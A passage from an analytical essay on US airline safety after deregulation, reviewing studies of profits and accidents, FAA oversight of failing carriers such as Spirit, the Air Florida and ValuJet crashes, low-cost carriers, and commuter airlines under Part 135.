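Pérez-Granja and colleagues did their own study of 94 US airlines, using quarterly data from 1991 to 2018. Using a Poisson model, as Rose had, they found that a margin 5 points higher went with about 5 percent more accidents, almost exactly the reverse of her estimate. They measured profit as a share of costs instead of revenue, but that alone would not reverse the result.

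They think the Poisson model is misleading here, because accidents had become so rare that nearly all quarterly counts were zero. Accidents also varied more between airlines than a Poisson model allows, which can make weak results look significant. They preferred a two-part model that estimates the chance that an airline is in an accident-free group in a given quarter and, if it is not, how many accidents to expect. More profitable airlines were more likely to be in the accident-free group, but among airlines outside it, the more profitable ones had more accidents. Their accidents killed fewer people, and profits had no clear relation to incidents.

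These results are hard to interpret. Every operating airline has some risk of an accident, so the accident-free group is a statistical convenience rather than a real set of airlines. Only 11 airlines had any deaths, which is too few for firm conclusions about severity. In at least one quarter, the data show an airline's income at 51 times its costs. Such extreme values, whether real or mistaken, can distort an average effect.

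### Risk near the profit target

In 2013, Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University offered an explanation for the conflicting results. Most researchers had assumed that accidents either rise or fall steadily as profits increase. Madsen tested whether accidents depend instead on how close an airline comes to its profit target, which he estimated from its recent performance. According to the university, he studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents and 5,829 incidents.

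Madsen found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. For every 10 percent by which profits differed from the target, in either direction, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent. He found a similar pattern for incidents. He suggests that people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realising it, and does not think managers deliberately trade safety for profit.

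If he is right, a straight line fitted to profits and accidents could slope up, slope down or stay flat, depending on which airlines and years a researcher chose. Pérez-Granja and colleagues found something similar when they sorted airlines by profit margin. Expected accidents were highest among airlines in the middle and lower among the most and least profitable. However, they compared airlines with one another rather than comparing each airline with its own target.

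Madsen's result complicates the case against deregulation, because it implies that an airline with very heavy losses is safer than one that almost meets its goals. It also seems to conflict with Rose's finding that the same airline had more accidents in its financially bad years. But Rose's data mostly come from earlier decades, and she did not test whether accidents peak at intermediate levels of financial performance, so both could be right about the airlines they studied.

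Profit may also be too crude a measure to give consistent results. Groff points out that an airline can raise its profits by flying more, which exposes it to more risk, or lower them by spending more on training, which makes it safer. Even higher maintenance spending is ambiguous, since it could reflect more care or ageing planes that keep breaking down.

### How money might affect safety

Wang and colleagues (2013) studied US airlines from 1991 to 2008 and found no direct link between financial health and accidents. But according to Pérez-Granja and colleagues, Wang's model included an indirect link, in which finances affect spending on safety and that spending reduces accidents. Airlines also spent more on safety after an accident, so a simple comparison of spending with accidents could misleadingly make the spending look useless or even harmful.

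Stamolampros examined whether fuel prices and the state of the economy affect airline safety. Most of the measures he tested were strongly associated with safety, which he took as support for the theory that airlines lower their standards when money is short. He considered whether managers might cut corners or worried and overworked staff might make more mistakes. After analysing airlines' accounts, safety violations and employee satisfaction, he concluded that managers' decisions were the more likely cause.

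Evidence that struggling airlines provide worse service does not show whether they have more accidents. Phillips and Sertsios (2011), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, treat an airline's choice of quality as a trade-off between cash now and revenue later, and measure quality partly by mishandled baggage. Passengers notice a lost suitcase and may book with another airline next time, so cutting back on baggage handling soon costs an airline revenue. Passengers cannot see a postponed repair, so an airline short of cash might protect its visible service and cut maintenance instead. Or it might let its service decline while the FAA's rules prevent similar cuts in maintenance.

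### How the FAA watches struggling airlines

The FAA's policy is to inspect financially troubled airlines more closely, according to AviationPros' *FAA Not Keeping Up With Changes*. This policy faced a severe test after the attacks of September 2001. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Safety Oversight of an Air Carrier Industry in Transition* (2005) reported that the large hub airlines had lost $37.2 billion in four years. The five of these airlines it examined had cut 9,920 pilots and 12,873 mechanics from 2001 to 2003 and closed 42 maintenance facilities.

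All five airlines had record losses and were making similar cuts, but inspectors increased their surveillance only at the three in or near bankruptcy. Inspectors did not complete 938 (26 percent) of the 3,541 inspections planned at the five airlines for the 2003 fiscal year. More than half of the missed inspections were in areas where inspectors had already identified risks. The FAA's database did not record one airline's bankruptcy for six of the seven months it had lasted.

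The auditors reported that FAA inspectors at one airline thought stress and fatigue might have contributed to a series of incidents, because pilots were flying extra hours to make up for pay cuts. Yet despite heavy losses and incomplete inspections, no large US passenger airline had a fatal crash for more than three years during this period, which counts against a strong link between finances and safety at large airlines. Newer aircraft and improvements in the airlines' own safety monitoring may have helped.

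A small airline did have a fatal crash soon afterwards. In December 2005 the right wing of a Chalk's Ocean Airways seaplane broke off shortly after take-off from Miami, and all 20 people on board died. The NTSB blamed the airline for failing to find and properly repair cracks in the wing, and the FAA for failing to correct the airline's maintenance programme.

Groff writes that the government had warnings before the crash. A Transportation Department analyst reviewing the airline's fitness learned that it had cancelled several flights because of maintenance problems. The analyst asked the FAA inspector about other signs of trouble, then postponed a decision, partly because another company might soon buy Chalk's. FAA guidance suggested that inspectors should have adjusted their surveillance because of the airline's finances and staff turnover, but they did not. The crash fits Rose's finding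 that the link is strongest at small airlines, though one case cannot confirm it.

In March 2006 the FAA gave inspectors a system for scoring airlines. In one part of it, they check whether an airline is selling assets, losing valuable suppliers, or postponing optional spending such as training. An airline doing all three scores 1 or 2 out of 10, while a financially stable one scores 10. The inspectors add up the scores from several such tests, and must formally assess the risks if the total is low. The agency had also tried keeping a list of "distressed carriers", but found that it could not defend the ratings. Groff concludes that no financial measure reliably predicts safety problems, so the system still depends on inspectors' judgement.

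### Spirit Airlines

The very low-fare carrier Spirit Airlines was in financial trouble for years before it closed in 2026. It lost more than $2.5 billion between the start of 2020 and its first bankruptcy filing in November 2024, according to *Spirit Airlines files for bankruptcy again, and flight attendants union warns* (Yamat, 2025). It emerged from bankruptcy in March 2025 and filed again that August, with $2.4 billion in long-term debt. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *How Spirit's 1st Bankruptcy Sowed The Seeds Of Its Collapse* think it changed too little about its operations during the first bankruptcy.

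Fuel prices then rose sharply because of conflict in the Middle East. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering $500 million in loans in return for a possible stake in Spirit. The talks failed, and the airline stopped flying on 2 May 2026, according to Joel Rose's NPR report *Spirit Airlines ceases operations after escalating financial struggles* (2026).

Spirit had several of the warning signs in the FAA's 2006 guidance. It had gone bankrupt twice, and in August 2025 it was considering selling aircraft and property. It also planned to furlough about 270 pilots and demote 140 captains to first officer. In response to the 2005 audit, an FAA official had said that a shrinking airline might not need more inspections, but that inspectors might want to check whether staff had been properly retrained for different jobs. That advice would apply to the demoted captains.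 But Spirit's planes were relatively new, so it was probably less tempted to postpone expensive repairs than an airline with an old fleet.

The government knew about Spirit's problems. CBS News reported that the Transportation Secretary met regularly with the discount airlines, and WFTV's *Spirit Airlines faces uncertainty as federal officials monitor a possible industry shakeup* described officials following reports of Spirit's possible liquidation. But both stories concern Spirit's survival and the effects on travellers and airports, and don't establish whether FAA inspectors visited more often or what they found. Spirit's collapse therefore provides little evidence about how well the FAA now monitors a failing airline.

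Even a clean safety record during the bankruptcies would not show that inspection had worked. Suppose an airline makes 200,000 flights a year, and financial trouble doubles its risk of a fatal accident from the recent worldwide average of one per 5.6 million flights. It would still have about a 90 percent chance of going 18 months without one. Inspection records would be much better evidence of whether inspection worked than a period without a fatal accident.

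### What the link implies about deregulation

Even if low profits cause accidents, the 1978 Act would have caused accidents this way only to the extent that it lowered profits. By Kahn's figures, the industry's average profit margin was only 1.2 percentage points lower in 1979–86 than in 1970–77. Rose's main estimate implies that a drop of this size would increase accidents by about 1.2 percent, which is two or three more accidents per decade in an industry that had about 216. Even her much larger estimate for small airlines, applied to the whole industry, would imply an increase of only about 3 percent.

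This calculation is rough because Kahn's margin may not be the same as Rose's operating margin, and recession and fuel prices also reduced profits after 1978. An industry average also doesn't show how badly some airlines did. If deregulation produced many small, loss-making airlines, accidents could have increased by more than the average suggests. But deregulation's effect on accidents through lower profits would have to be many times larger than Rose's estimates imply to explain a noticeable change in the national accident rate.

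Rose does not treat her results as an argument for or against deregulation. She sees them mainly as a reason for the FAA to focus its inspections on smaller airlines with falling profits. Madsen would instead focus on airlines close to their profit targets. Other evidence, including the Chalk's crash, supports Rose's advice more than Madsen's, but nobody has shown that using airlines' finances to decide which ones to inspect prevents accidents.

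## Were new and low-cost airlines less safe?

According to Savage, early concern about the safety of new jet airlines began with the crash of an Air Florida Boeing 737 in Washington on 13 January 1982. The plane took off from National Airport in a snowstorm, hit a crowded bridge less than a mile beyond the runway and fell into the frozen Potomac River. Seventy-four of the 79 people on board died, as did four people in vehicles on the bridge. Before deregulation, Air Florida was a small airline that flew only within Florida. It then expanded very quickly, so critics could blame the crash on opening the industry to newcomers.

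### Air Florida Flight 90

The NTSB's *Air Florida, Inc., Boeing 737-222, N62AF, Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982) describes a series of mistakes by the two pilots. American Airlines mechanics, working for Air Florida under contract, finished de-icing the plane at 3:10 p.m. Snow then fell on it for 49 minutes before it got clearance to take off at 3:59. When a tug could not push the plane back on the icy ramp, the crew ran the engines in reverse for 30 to 90 seconds, although the tug's driver warned them that American did not allow this. The engines blew snow and slush towards the front of the plane.

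The captain then answered "off" to the checklist item for engine anti-ice, the system that keeps the engine inlets free of ice. Ice blocked the pressure probes in the inlets. Pilots of this model set take-off power using a gauge that shows the ratio of exhaust pressure to inlet pressure, and a blocked probe makes the gauge read too high. The gauge showed 2.04, the correct value for take-off, when the true ratio was about 1.70, so the engines were producing much less thrust than the pilots thought.

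The pilots knew there was ice on the wings but did not go back for more de-icing. While they waited to take off, the first officer described a quarter to half an inch of ice on his side. They seem to have expected hot exhaust from the jet ahead to help clear the wings, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a later account of the accident.

As the plane gathered speed, the first officer, who was flying, said several times that something did not look right. The captain disagreed and let the take-off continue. The NTSB calculated that the pilots could have stopped safely on the runway even from 120 knots. After take-off, the ice made the plane's nose pitch up, and an alarm warned that the wings were about to lose lift. Full power then would probably have saved the plane. The NTSB believed that the pilots hesitated to use it because their training had taught them not to exceed the engines'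 normal limits.

Both pilots held valid certificates, but the captain had twice failed competence checks. In May 1980 an examiner found fault with his use of checklists, adherence to regulations, and approaches and landings, and he could not fly as a 737 captain again until he passed another check that August. In April 1981 he failed a check that showed gaps in his knowledge of the aircraft's systems and limits, then passed a new test three days later. As a captain, he had made only eight take-offs or landings in freezing or near-freezing conditions with snow or rain. The first officer had made two at Air Florida.

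Major trunk airlines told the NTSB that their new captains had served an average of 14 years in more junior positions. Air Florida's captain had flown jets for about 1,200 hours as a first officer before his promotion. The NTSB thought he had missed the "seasoning experience" that pilots normally gain in that job, because Air Florida grew so fast from 1977 to 1981 that it promoted pilots faster than usual. Deregulation could have contributed to the accident by letting the airline add routes quickly, which created jobs for captains that less experienced pilots filled.

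But the NTSB listed the crew's limited winter experience only as a contributing factor, along with the long delay after de-icing and the 737's known tendency to pitch up when ice forms on the front of its wings. The Miami Herald reported that an Air Florida lawyer called the decision to take off "prudent" and blamed the plane's design. Savage attributes the crash partly to poor pilot certification. If he is right, the government's standards were partly at fault, since both pilots met them.

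### Fatal accidents or all accidents?

One crash cannot show whether new airlines were generally more dangerous, so several economists compared the safety records of new and established airlines. The most alarming result came from Barnett and Higgins (1989), who found, according to Rose, that a passenger's risk of dying on a US domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. But in the later period, the risk was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones, about 14 times as high. If these two groups made up the whole industry, the new airlines would have flown about 5 percent of the flights but accounted for about 40 percent of the risk.

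Kanafani and Keeler (1989) compared 25 new entrants with 20 established airlines from 1982 to 1985 and found that the new entrants did no worse on accidents, near-collisions, maintenance spending or the FAA's special inspections of 1984. They found weak evidence that new entrants spent relatively more on maintenance and had fewer near-collisions, although Rose warns that the new entrants may just have reported fewer.

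Evans studied about 100 airlines and found that new entrants were safer than established airlines after allowing for other differences. Rose calculates from Evans's estimates that new entrants had 44 percent as many accidents per departure. Oster and Zorn (1989) found no significant difference between the two groups on five of six measures, including passenger deaths per million boardings. The exception was fatal accidents per departure.

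| Study | Years | Measure | New airlines compared with established ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Higgins | 1979–86 | Passenger's risk of death per flight | About 14 times as high |
| Oster and Zorn | 1979–85 | Fatal accidents per departure | About 4 times as high |
| Oster and Zorn | 1979–85 | All accidents per departure | No significant difference |
| Kanafani and Keeler | 1982–85 | All accidents per departure | No significant difference |
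| Evans | 1971–87 | All accidents per departure | 56 percent lower |

The new airlines look worse only when researchers count deaths or fatal accidents. Barnett and Higgins's result depends on three crashes, each at a different one of the 19 new airlines. With so few crashes, a rough statistical estimate can only place the true risk between about 1 in 4 million and 1 in 300,000. Even 1 in 4 million is nearly three times the risk they found on established airlines, so chance probably does not explain the whole gap.

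The other 16 airlines' clean records are also weak evidence that they were safe. Three crashes among 19 airlines is an average of 0.16 each, so a new airline of average size and risk for the group would have had about an 85 percent chance of no fatal crash in the whole period. Nobody could have used these records to tell the safe new airlines from the dangerous ones.

The total number of accidents is less affected by chance, but many accidents, such as seatbelt injuries, reveal little about how well an airline is run. A group of airlines could have an ordinary number of accidents overall and still be more likely to make the kind of mistake that destroys a plane.

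Two findings suggest that this may have happened. Oster and Zorn attributed 0.60 accidents per million departures to pilot error at the newer airlines, compared with 0.16 at the trunk airlines. Rose found that airlines with more operating experience had fewer fatal accidents and fewer incidents, but experience made little difference to the total number of accidents. Inexperience may therefore have made the worst accidents more likely without noticeably raising the total. But her results come from airlines of all ages, so they are only indirect evidence about new ones.

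### Which airlines counted as new

The studies also used different definitions of a new airline. World Airways had flown charters for decades before it began scheduled interstate service. Pacific Southwest had flown scheduled flights within California since 1948. People Express was a completely new company. Rose notes that most studies grouped all three types together.

One airline, World Airways, made new airlines as a group look worse in studies of fatal accidents. It had two accidents in 1981–85 and flew so little that its rate was more than 51 per million departures. The next highest rate in Rose's sample was 12.5. World's rate implies only about 39,000 flights in those five years, so one fewer accident would have halved the rate.

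Kanafani and Keeler classed Pacific Southwest as established but classed Southwest, a similar airline that had flown only within Texas, as new. They also counted Braniff and Continental as new because both had restarted after bankruptcy, although their statistical model allowed for the special position of these two. A restarted airline may have financial problems and new managers, but it can also have experienced pilots and mechanics, so it is a poor test of whether inexperience is dangerous.

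Which airlines a study should count as new entrants depends on the concern it is testing. A study of inexperience should include People Express but arguably not World. For a study of price competition, an old charter airline entering new markets is as relevant as a new company. Evans got much the same result with or without former charter and intrastate airlines, so the result is unlikely to be due to his definition.

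Evans suggested that new entrants did well because the government watched them more closely. GAO's finding that FAA inspectors put certification ahead of routine inspection gives this some support. But a new airline would lose this advantage once it had its certificate, especially if it then grew quickly.

### The new airlines of the 1990s

A second generation of new airlines had appeared by the early 1990s. Savage compared 14 new entrants, including ValuJet, Kiwi, Reno Air and Spirit, with 14 established airlines from 1991 to 1995.

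| Rate per 100,000 departures, 1991–95 | Established airlines | New entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and incidents | 5.05 | 7.59 |
| Near-collisions in the air | 0.99 | 1.70 |
| Pilot deviations | 2.46 | 1.48 |

The new entrants had 50 percent more accidents and incidents per departure than the established airlines. They made about 145,000 flights a year, so their rate implies about 55 accidents and incidents in five years, compared with about 37 at the established airlines' rate. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Fatal accidents are too rare to provide a useful test with so few flights. At the average rate for large airlines, the new entrants would have had only about one every 20 years.

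The other two rows are harder to interpret. Pilot deviations, in which pilots break a flying rule or depart from an air traffic control instruction, were less common at new entrants. Near-collisions were more common, but Savage points out that they depend on where an airline flies and may not be the airline's fault. He had time only to compare averages, without allowing for differences in routes or aircraft, but he expected a more careful study to show that recent new entrants were less safe.

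A 1996 GAO study supported him. It found that jet airlines with less than five years' experience had higher incident rates than older airlines and that the FAA took enforcement action against them more often. Enforcement actions are weaker evidence than incidents, because the FAA is likely to discover more violations at an airline it inspects more often.

Savage later concluded that the new entrants of the early 1980s were not noticeably less safe than established airlines, but that those of the early 1990s were. The difference between the two generations may be smaller than it seems, because Kanafani and Keeler counted accidents, whereas the later comparisons relied heavily on incidents. Rose's results suggest that inexperience affects incidents more than total accidents, so the same kind of airline could have looked normal in Kanafani and Keeler's study and less safe in the later ones.

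Savage classed Southwest and America West as established by the 1990s, although both had entered interstate service after deregulation. This makes sense in a study of inexperience, but it means the "new" group always leaves out the most successful newcomers, so the group should not be used to judge the full effect of free entry on the industry.

### ValuJet Flight 592

ValuJet was the most notorious new airline of the 1990s. It began flying in October 1993 with two planes and had about 50 by the spring of 1996. On 11 May 1996 one of them, an ageing DC-9, caught fire shortly after leaving Miami for Atlanta and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

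The NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997) traces the fire to work on other aircraft. ValuJet had agreed to buy three used McDonnell Douglas jets and sent them to SabreTech, a maintenance contractor in Miami. Most of the oxygen generators on two of these planes were past their 12-year service life, so ValuJet told SabreTech to replace all the generators on both.

An oxygen generator is a steel cylinder that supplies oxygen to the masks above passengers' seats. The ones involved here were less than ten inches long. Pulling a mask removes a pin, which takes one to four pounds of force. Without the pin, a spring-loaded hammer sets off a small explosive charge, which starts a chemical reaction that releases oxygen and heats the outside of the cylinder to about 450 to 500°F.

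The instructions required mechanics to put a safety cap on any generator that could still produce oxygen. The manufacturer's manual also required them to set off each one safely before throwing it away. ValuJet's work card, a list of steps for mechanics to sign, included the cap and a warning about heat but left out the final step on storage and disposal. SabreTech had the full manual. According to AVweb's *Close-Up*, SabreTech's workers did not fit the caps, and a clerk labelled the generators "empty" without understanding the danger.

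SabreTech sent the generators back to ValuJet in five boxes. A ValuJet ramp agent showed the shipping ticket to the first officer of Flight 592, who was deciding whether to accept the cargo. The agent told investigators that the two did not discuss the words "Oxy Cannisters" and "Empty" on the ticket. Workers loaded the boxes into the forward hold with three aircraft tyres. ValuJet was not supposed to carry hazardous materials, but the NTSB found that the airline had failed to make sure its own and its contractors' staff knew this.

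About six minutes after take-off, the pilots heard an unexplained sound, and 12 seconds later the captain reported an electrical problem. People in the cabin were soon shouting that there was a fire. The pilots turned back towards Miami, but the plane crashed less than four minutes after the sound. The hold had no smoke detector or fire extinguisher, and the generators supplied the fire with oxygen. The NTSB concluded that a smoke or fire alarm would have warned the pilots sooner and given them more time to land.

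The NTSB blamed SabreTech for failing to prepare, pack and identify the generators properly; ValuJet for failing to supervise its maintenance contractors; and the FAA for failing to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in this type of hold. The lack of this equipment was a danger at any airline with similar aircraft, but the failure to supervise contractors supports the criticism that ValuJet had grown too fast to manage its maintenance properly.

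The FAA had known about safety problems at ValuJet for months before the crash. An internal report dated 14 February 1996 suggested that the agency consider making the airline go through certification again immediately. Later that month, the FAA instead began a 120-day special inspection, which was still under way when the plane crashed. The NTSB listed the FAA's inadequate monitoring of ValuJet's maintenance, including its supervision of contractors, as a contributing factor. It also faulted the agency for not responding adequately to earlier fires involving oxygen generators.

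After the crash, many news stories reported irregular maintenance and in-flight problems at ValuJet. Mary Schiavo, who was still inspector general, argued publicly with the heads of the FAA and the Department of Transportation, who defended the airline's safety. ValuJet stopped flying on 17 June 1996 under an agreement with the FAA and resumed a much smaller service on 30 September. Savage notes that senior FAA officials retired or resigned over the affair.

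Recertification might have prevented the crash by exposing the lack of supervision at SabreTech or by slowing the growth that made supervision difficult. But inspectors could still have approved ValuJet's written procedures without discovering that a contractor's workers did not follow them. The FAA's long delay in acting is better evidence against the FAA than against letting new airlines into the market.

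### Is low cost itself the risk?

Most of the new airlines charged low fares, so it is hard to separate the effects of low costs from those of inexperience in their safety records. Southwest is a better test because it has been a low-cost carrier for more than half a century. From 1971 to 2021, only one of its passengers died in an accident, when debris from a broken engine blade smashed a window in 2018. A child in a car also died when a Southwest plane slid off a runway in Chicago in 2005. In Europe, Ryanair began flying in 1985 and easyJet in 1995, and no passenger on either airline had died in a crash by the end of 2024.

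These airlines show that an airline can have both low costs and a very good safety record. Part of their advantage comes from flying few types of aircraft, which simplifies training and maintenance. ValuJet also had low costs, but it was growing very quickly with old aircraft and relied on contractors it did not supervise properly.

A low fare does not prove that an airline spends little on safety. Savage describes a theory by the economist Carl Shapiro in which customers assume that every new company's product is poor. A careful new airline then has to sell its tickets as cheaply as a careless one until customers learn the difference. It can charge more once it has a reputation to protect.

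Comparing low-cost and traditional airlines worldwide can be misleading because risk varies so much between countries. Barnett (2010) calculated the risk of death per flight from 2000 to 2007 for three groups of countries, which Oster and colleagues list.

| Countries where the airlines were based | Risk of death per flight, 2000–07 |
|---|---|
| Richest countries, including the United States, Britain and Ireland | 1 in 14 million |
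| Advancing countries, including South Korea, Brazil and China | 1 in 2 million |
| Other countries | 1 in 800,000 |

Indonesia is in the last group, so an Indonesian low-cost carrier could have a much worse record than Ryanair and still be typical of its country. Barnett found no significant differences within the groups, but he did not compare business models or adjust for the age of an airline's aircraft. A fair test of low-cost carriers would compare them with traditional airlines that fly similar planes in the same country.

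An airline that makes a million flights a year, with a risk of one fatal crash per 14 million flights, has about a 50 percent chance of going ten years without one. But Southwest, Ryanair and easyJet have each gone several decades without a major disaster, which is harder to explain by luck alone and is strong evidence against the idea that low-cost flying is inherently dangerous.

Lion Air, Indonesia's largest low-cost carrier, is often cited as a counterexample. Its Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. Several concerned the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Others concerned the airline, which kept the plane in service after a similar problem on its previous flight. The crew's report of that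 problem had left out important details.

The investigators found serious failings in the airline's reporting and maintenance, but they did not attribute the accident to low fares. Indonesia's wider safety problems also affected traditional airlines. The European Union's 2007 ban on Indonesian airlines covered both Lion Air and Garuda, the full-service national carrier. Lion Air took longer to satisfy European officials, who lifted the ban on Garuda in 2009 and on Lion Air in 2016.

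Jeju Air, a South Korean low-cost carrier, had its first fatal crash on 29 December 2024. Flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800, landed at Muan with its wheels up, ran off the runway and hit a concrete-reinforced bank that supported navigation antennas. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died. South Korean investigators reported in January 2025 that they had found duck remains in both engines. In July they told victims' families that the pilots appeared to have shut down the less damaged engine, but they withheld the finding from publication after the families objected.

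Those findings raised questions about bird control, the pilots' actions and the airport's design, but none implicated Jeju Air's low-cost model. Bird strikes can disable the engines of any airline's planes, and the outcome depends heavily on where the plane comes down. In 2008, a Ryanair 737-800 lost power in both engines after hitting a flock of starlings while landing at Rome's Ciampino airport. Its landing gear partly collapsed on the runway, but everyone on board survived.

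## Commuter airlines from 1978 to the single safety standard of 1995

In many small towns, deregulation replaced a large airline's jet with a commuter airline's propeller plane. Commuter airlines had a much worse safety record, so critics could accept that both kinds of airline were becoming safer and still argue that the 1978 Act had moved passengers to the more dangerous kind.

### Why the jets left

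Jets suited long, busy routes and lost money on short ones with few passengers. Before 1978, passengers flying between major cities in effect subsidised flights to small communities, according to *Commuter and Large Air Carriers*, a Congressional Research Service report (Moore, 1995). Once airlines could choose their routes, they moved their jets to more profitable markets.

Commuter airlines had been taking over abandoned jet routes for years, so Oster and Zorn think the Act sped up a change that had already begun. They identified 55 communities that lost jets after 1978 and examined 60 routes from them. "Local service" airlines, which the CAB had licensed from 1944 to serve smaller places, had flown 45 of the 60.

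Service on these routes became more convenient. Between 1978 and 1986, the average number of flights each weekday rose from 2.88 to 6.29, and the average number of stops on the way to the nearest major hub fell from 0.59 to 0.30.

The replacement flights came under Part 135, which the government originally wrote for air taxis. According to the FAA's *Commuter Operations and General Certification and Operations Requirements* (1995), air taxis were mostly small local businesses with fewer than five planes. In the late 1960s manufacturers began building planes light enough for the air taxi rules but able to carry nearly 20 passengers. Some operators used these planes to run scheduled services much like the large airlines' services, but under less demanding rules.

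### What the 1978 rewrite required

The FAA rewrote Part 135 in 1978 because it expected commuter airlines to grow. It raised pilot qualifications closer to those at large airlines, required better training, and made maintenance procedures more detailed. Rose adds that commuter flights had to follow minimum equipment lists for the first time. The FAA also tightened the rules on weather reporting and managers' qualifications, and then required every commuter airline to requalify for its certificate.

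Passenger deaths on commuter airlines fell from 2.65 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 1.27 in 1979–85. Most of the improvement came in areas that the new rules covered. Deaths from equipment failure fell from 1.07 to 0.35 per million, and deaths from pilot error fell from 0.46 to 0.05. But Oster and Zorn's figures show that the improvement depended heavily on the size of the airline.

| Commuter airlines | Deaths per million boardings, 1970–78 | 1979–85 |
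|---|---|---|
| 20 largest | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Next 30 | 3.27 | 1.21 |
| All others | 13.32 | 4.08 |

Oster and Zorn suggest that the largest commuter airlines hardly improved because they already did most of what the FAA's new rules required. They credit those rules with the gains at smaller airlines. Their explanation is plausible, but many of the new rules did not apply to planes with nine or fewer seats, which the smallest airlines were most likely to fly. The death rate at those airlines still fell by more than two thirds, so the rules probably do not explain all of the improvement.

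Commuter airlines could be as safe as jet airlines even before the rewritten rules took full effect. Rose notes that the commuter partners of Allegheny, a large airline later called USAir, had a combined safety record from 1970 to 1980 that matched that of the jet airlines. She doubts that easier routes or better planes could fully explain this, which suggests that an airline's own spending and practices made a difference.

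### A commuter flight against the jet it replaced

Commuter airlines had 1.27 deaths per million boardings in 1979–85, compared with 0.38 for the trunk airlines, so the commuter risk was a little over three times as high. Widely quoted figures put it at 10 to 30 times the risk on jets, but these were based on deaths per passenger mile, which exaggerates the danger of short flights.

Oster and Zorn argue that this still overstates what passengers lost. On 55 of the 60 routes, the replacement was either one of the 20 largest commuter airlines or one of the 50 largest with a marketing partnership with a major airline. The death rate for the top 20 was 0.67. Commuter flights also made fewer stops. A passenger averaged 1.59 take-offs per trip on the old jet service and 1.30 on the commuter service, and most of the danger comes at take-off and landing. Rose works out the risk per million trips:

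- **Jet:** 0.38 × 1.59 = 0.60 deaths
- **Large commuter airline:** 0.67 × 1.30 = 0.87 deaths

By this estimate, the switch raised a passenger's risk by about 44 percent, or one extra death in nearly 4 million trips. Both figures slightly overstate the added risk, because the death rates already include some flights with stops.

The choice of jet airline matters more. The calculation uses the trunk airlines' death rate, although local service airlines had flown most of these routes. The local service airlines' rate was 0.65 in 1970–78 and 0.01 in 1979–85. The earlier figure would imply that the jets were more dangerous than the commuter planes, and the later one that the commuter planes were more than 50 times as dangerous as the jets. But local service and trunk airlines had the same rate of fatal accidents in 1979–85, 0.22 per million departures. The local service airlines were probably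 lucky that their accidents killed so few people, so the trunk airlines' death rate is the better guide to the risk jets would have posed.

Some of the new commuter passengers had previously driven to the hub airport. Oster and Zorn estimate 1.9 to 2.3 deaths per million passenger trips for that drive, assuming a distance of about 150 miles and an average of 1.5 people in the car. Switching to a commuter flight therefore reduced a driver's risk by much more than it increased a jet passenger's. One former driver for every four or five former jet passengers would have been enough to offset the added risk. Oster and Zorn did not measure how many people switched from driving, but with more than twice as many flights, that proportion does not seem unrealistic.

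### Larger planes and better engines

Commuter airlines continued to become safer after 1985. Moore reports that they had one fatal accident for every 92,000 hours of flying in 1978 and one for every 775,000 hours in 1994. The FAA made about 40 more changes to Part 135 in those years, including requirements for collision-avoidance equipment and devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

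The planes also changed. Savage gives these figures for the commuter fleet:

| | 1978 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the fleet | 1,195 | 2,170 |
| Share with piston engines | 74% | 26% |
| Share with turboprop engines | 23% | 72% |
| Share of passenger miles in planes with fewer than 20 seats | 80% | 21% |
| Share of passenger miles in planes with more than 40 seats | 7% | 31% |

Oster and Zorn note that piston engines have far more moving parts than turboprops (turbine engines that drive propellers) and are harder to maintain, especially for a small airline with few specialist mechanics or spare parts. From 1979 to 1985, deaths from equipment failure were about ten times as common at the smallest commuter airlines as at the 20 largest.

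By 1992–96, passengers on Part 135 airlines had a 46 percent higher risk of death per boarding than passengers on Part 121 airlines. After allowing for the extra stops on the old jet services, Savage puts the difference at about 20 percent. He estimates that the switch to commuter airlines caused between five and eight additional deaths a year from 1980 to 1996.

The comparison for the 1990s leaves out many of the best commuter airlines, because those with larger planes had moved to Part 121. Ten such airlines, flying propeller planes on short routes, had 2.38 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures in 1991–95, less than half the rate of the established jet airlines.

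Savage thinks the main reason for the improvement was growth in traffic, which required larger planes with turboprop engines. Deregulation contributed to that growth by letting large airlines leave small towns and build hubs that needed connecting flights. The Act's 56-seat exemption from route certificates also let commuter airlines buy larger planes, because the CAB had originally exempted only those weighing up to 12,500 pounds.

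Commuter airlines were already growing before 1978 and would probably have bought some turboprops without deregulation. Safety rules also discouraged larger planes. The FAA noted that some manufacturers kept new models to 19 seats because larger planes had to meet stricter design standards. Deregulation therefore probably brought better planes sooner, but nobody has measured how much sooner. Travellers in places that had always relied on commuter airlines would have benefited most, because in towns that had lost their jets, modern turboprops replaced planes that were already fairly safe.

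### How the double standard became a problem

During the 1980s commuter airlines became harder for passengers to recognise. Under code-sharing agreements, a large airline sold seats on a commuter airline's flights as its own. GAO counted about 10 such agreements in 1983 and 63 in 1987, when code-sharing airlines carried 90 percent of commuter passengers. The planes often had the large airline's name and colours but still flew under Part 135.

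Moore lists several ways in which those rules remained weaker. Part 121 set a minimum number of training hours for pilots, while Part 135 only required them to pass the relevant tests. Part 121 airlines had to give mechanics a day off each week and train ground staff in de-icing. They also needed licensed dispatchers to help plan each flight and warn the pilots about bad weather during it, whereas commuter pilots often did that planning alone.

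On 11 September 1991 Continental Express Flight 2574, a 30-seat turboprop, broke up in the air over Texas, killing all 14 people aboard. Mechanics had removed a row of screws from the front edge of the tail overnight, and the next shift returned the plane to service without replacing them. The NTSB blamed mechanics and inspectors for not following the airline's procedures, and also criticised the airline's managers and the FAA's surveillance. The crash adds little to the case for stricter rules, because nearly all commuter airlines with planes of this size already used the same kind of maintenance programme as large airlines.

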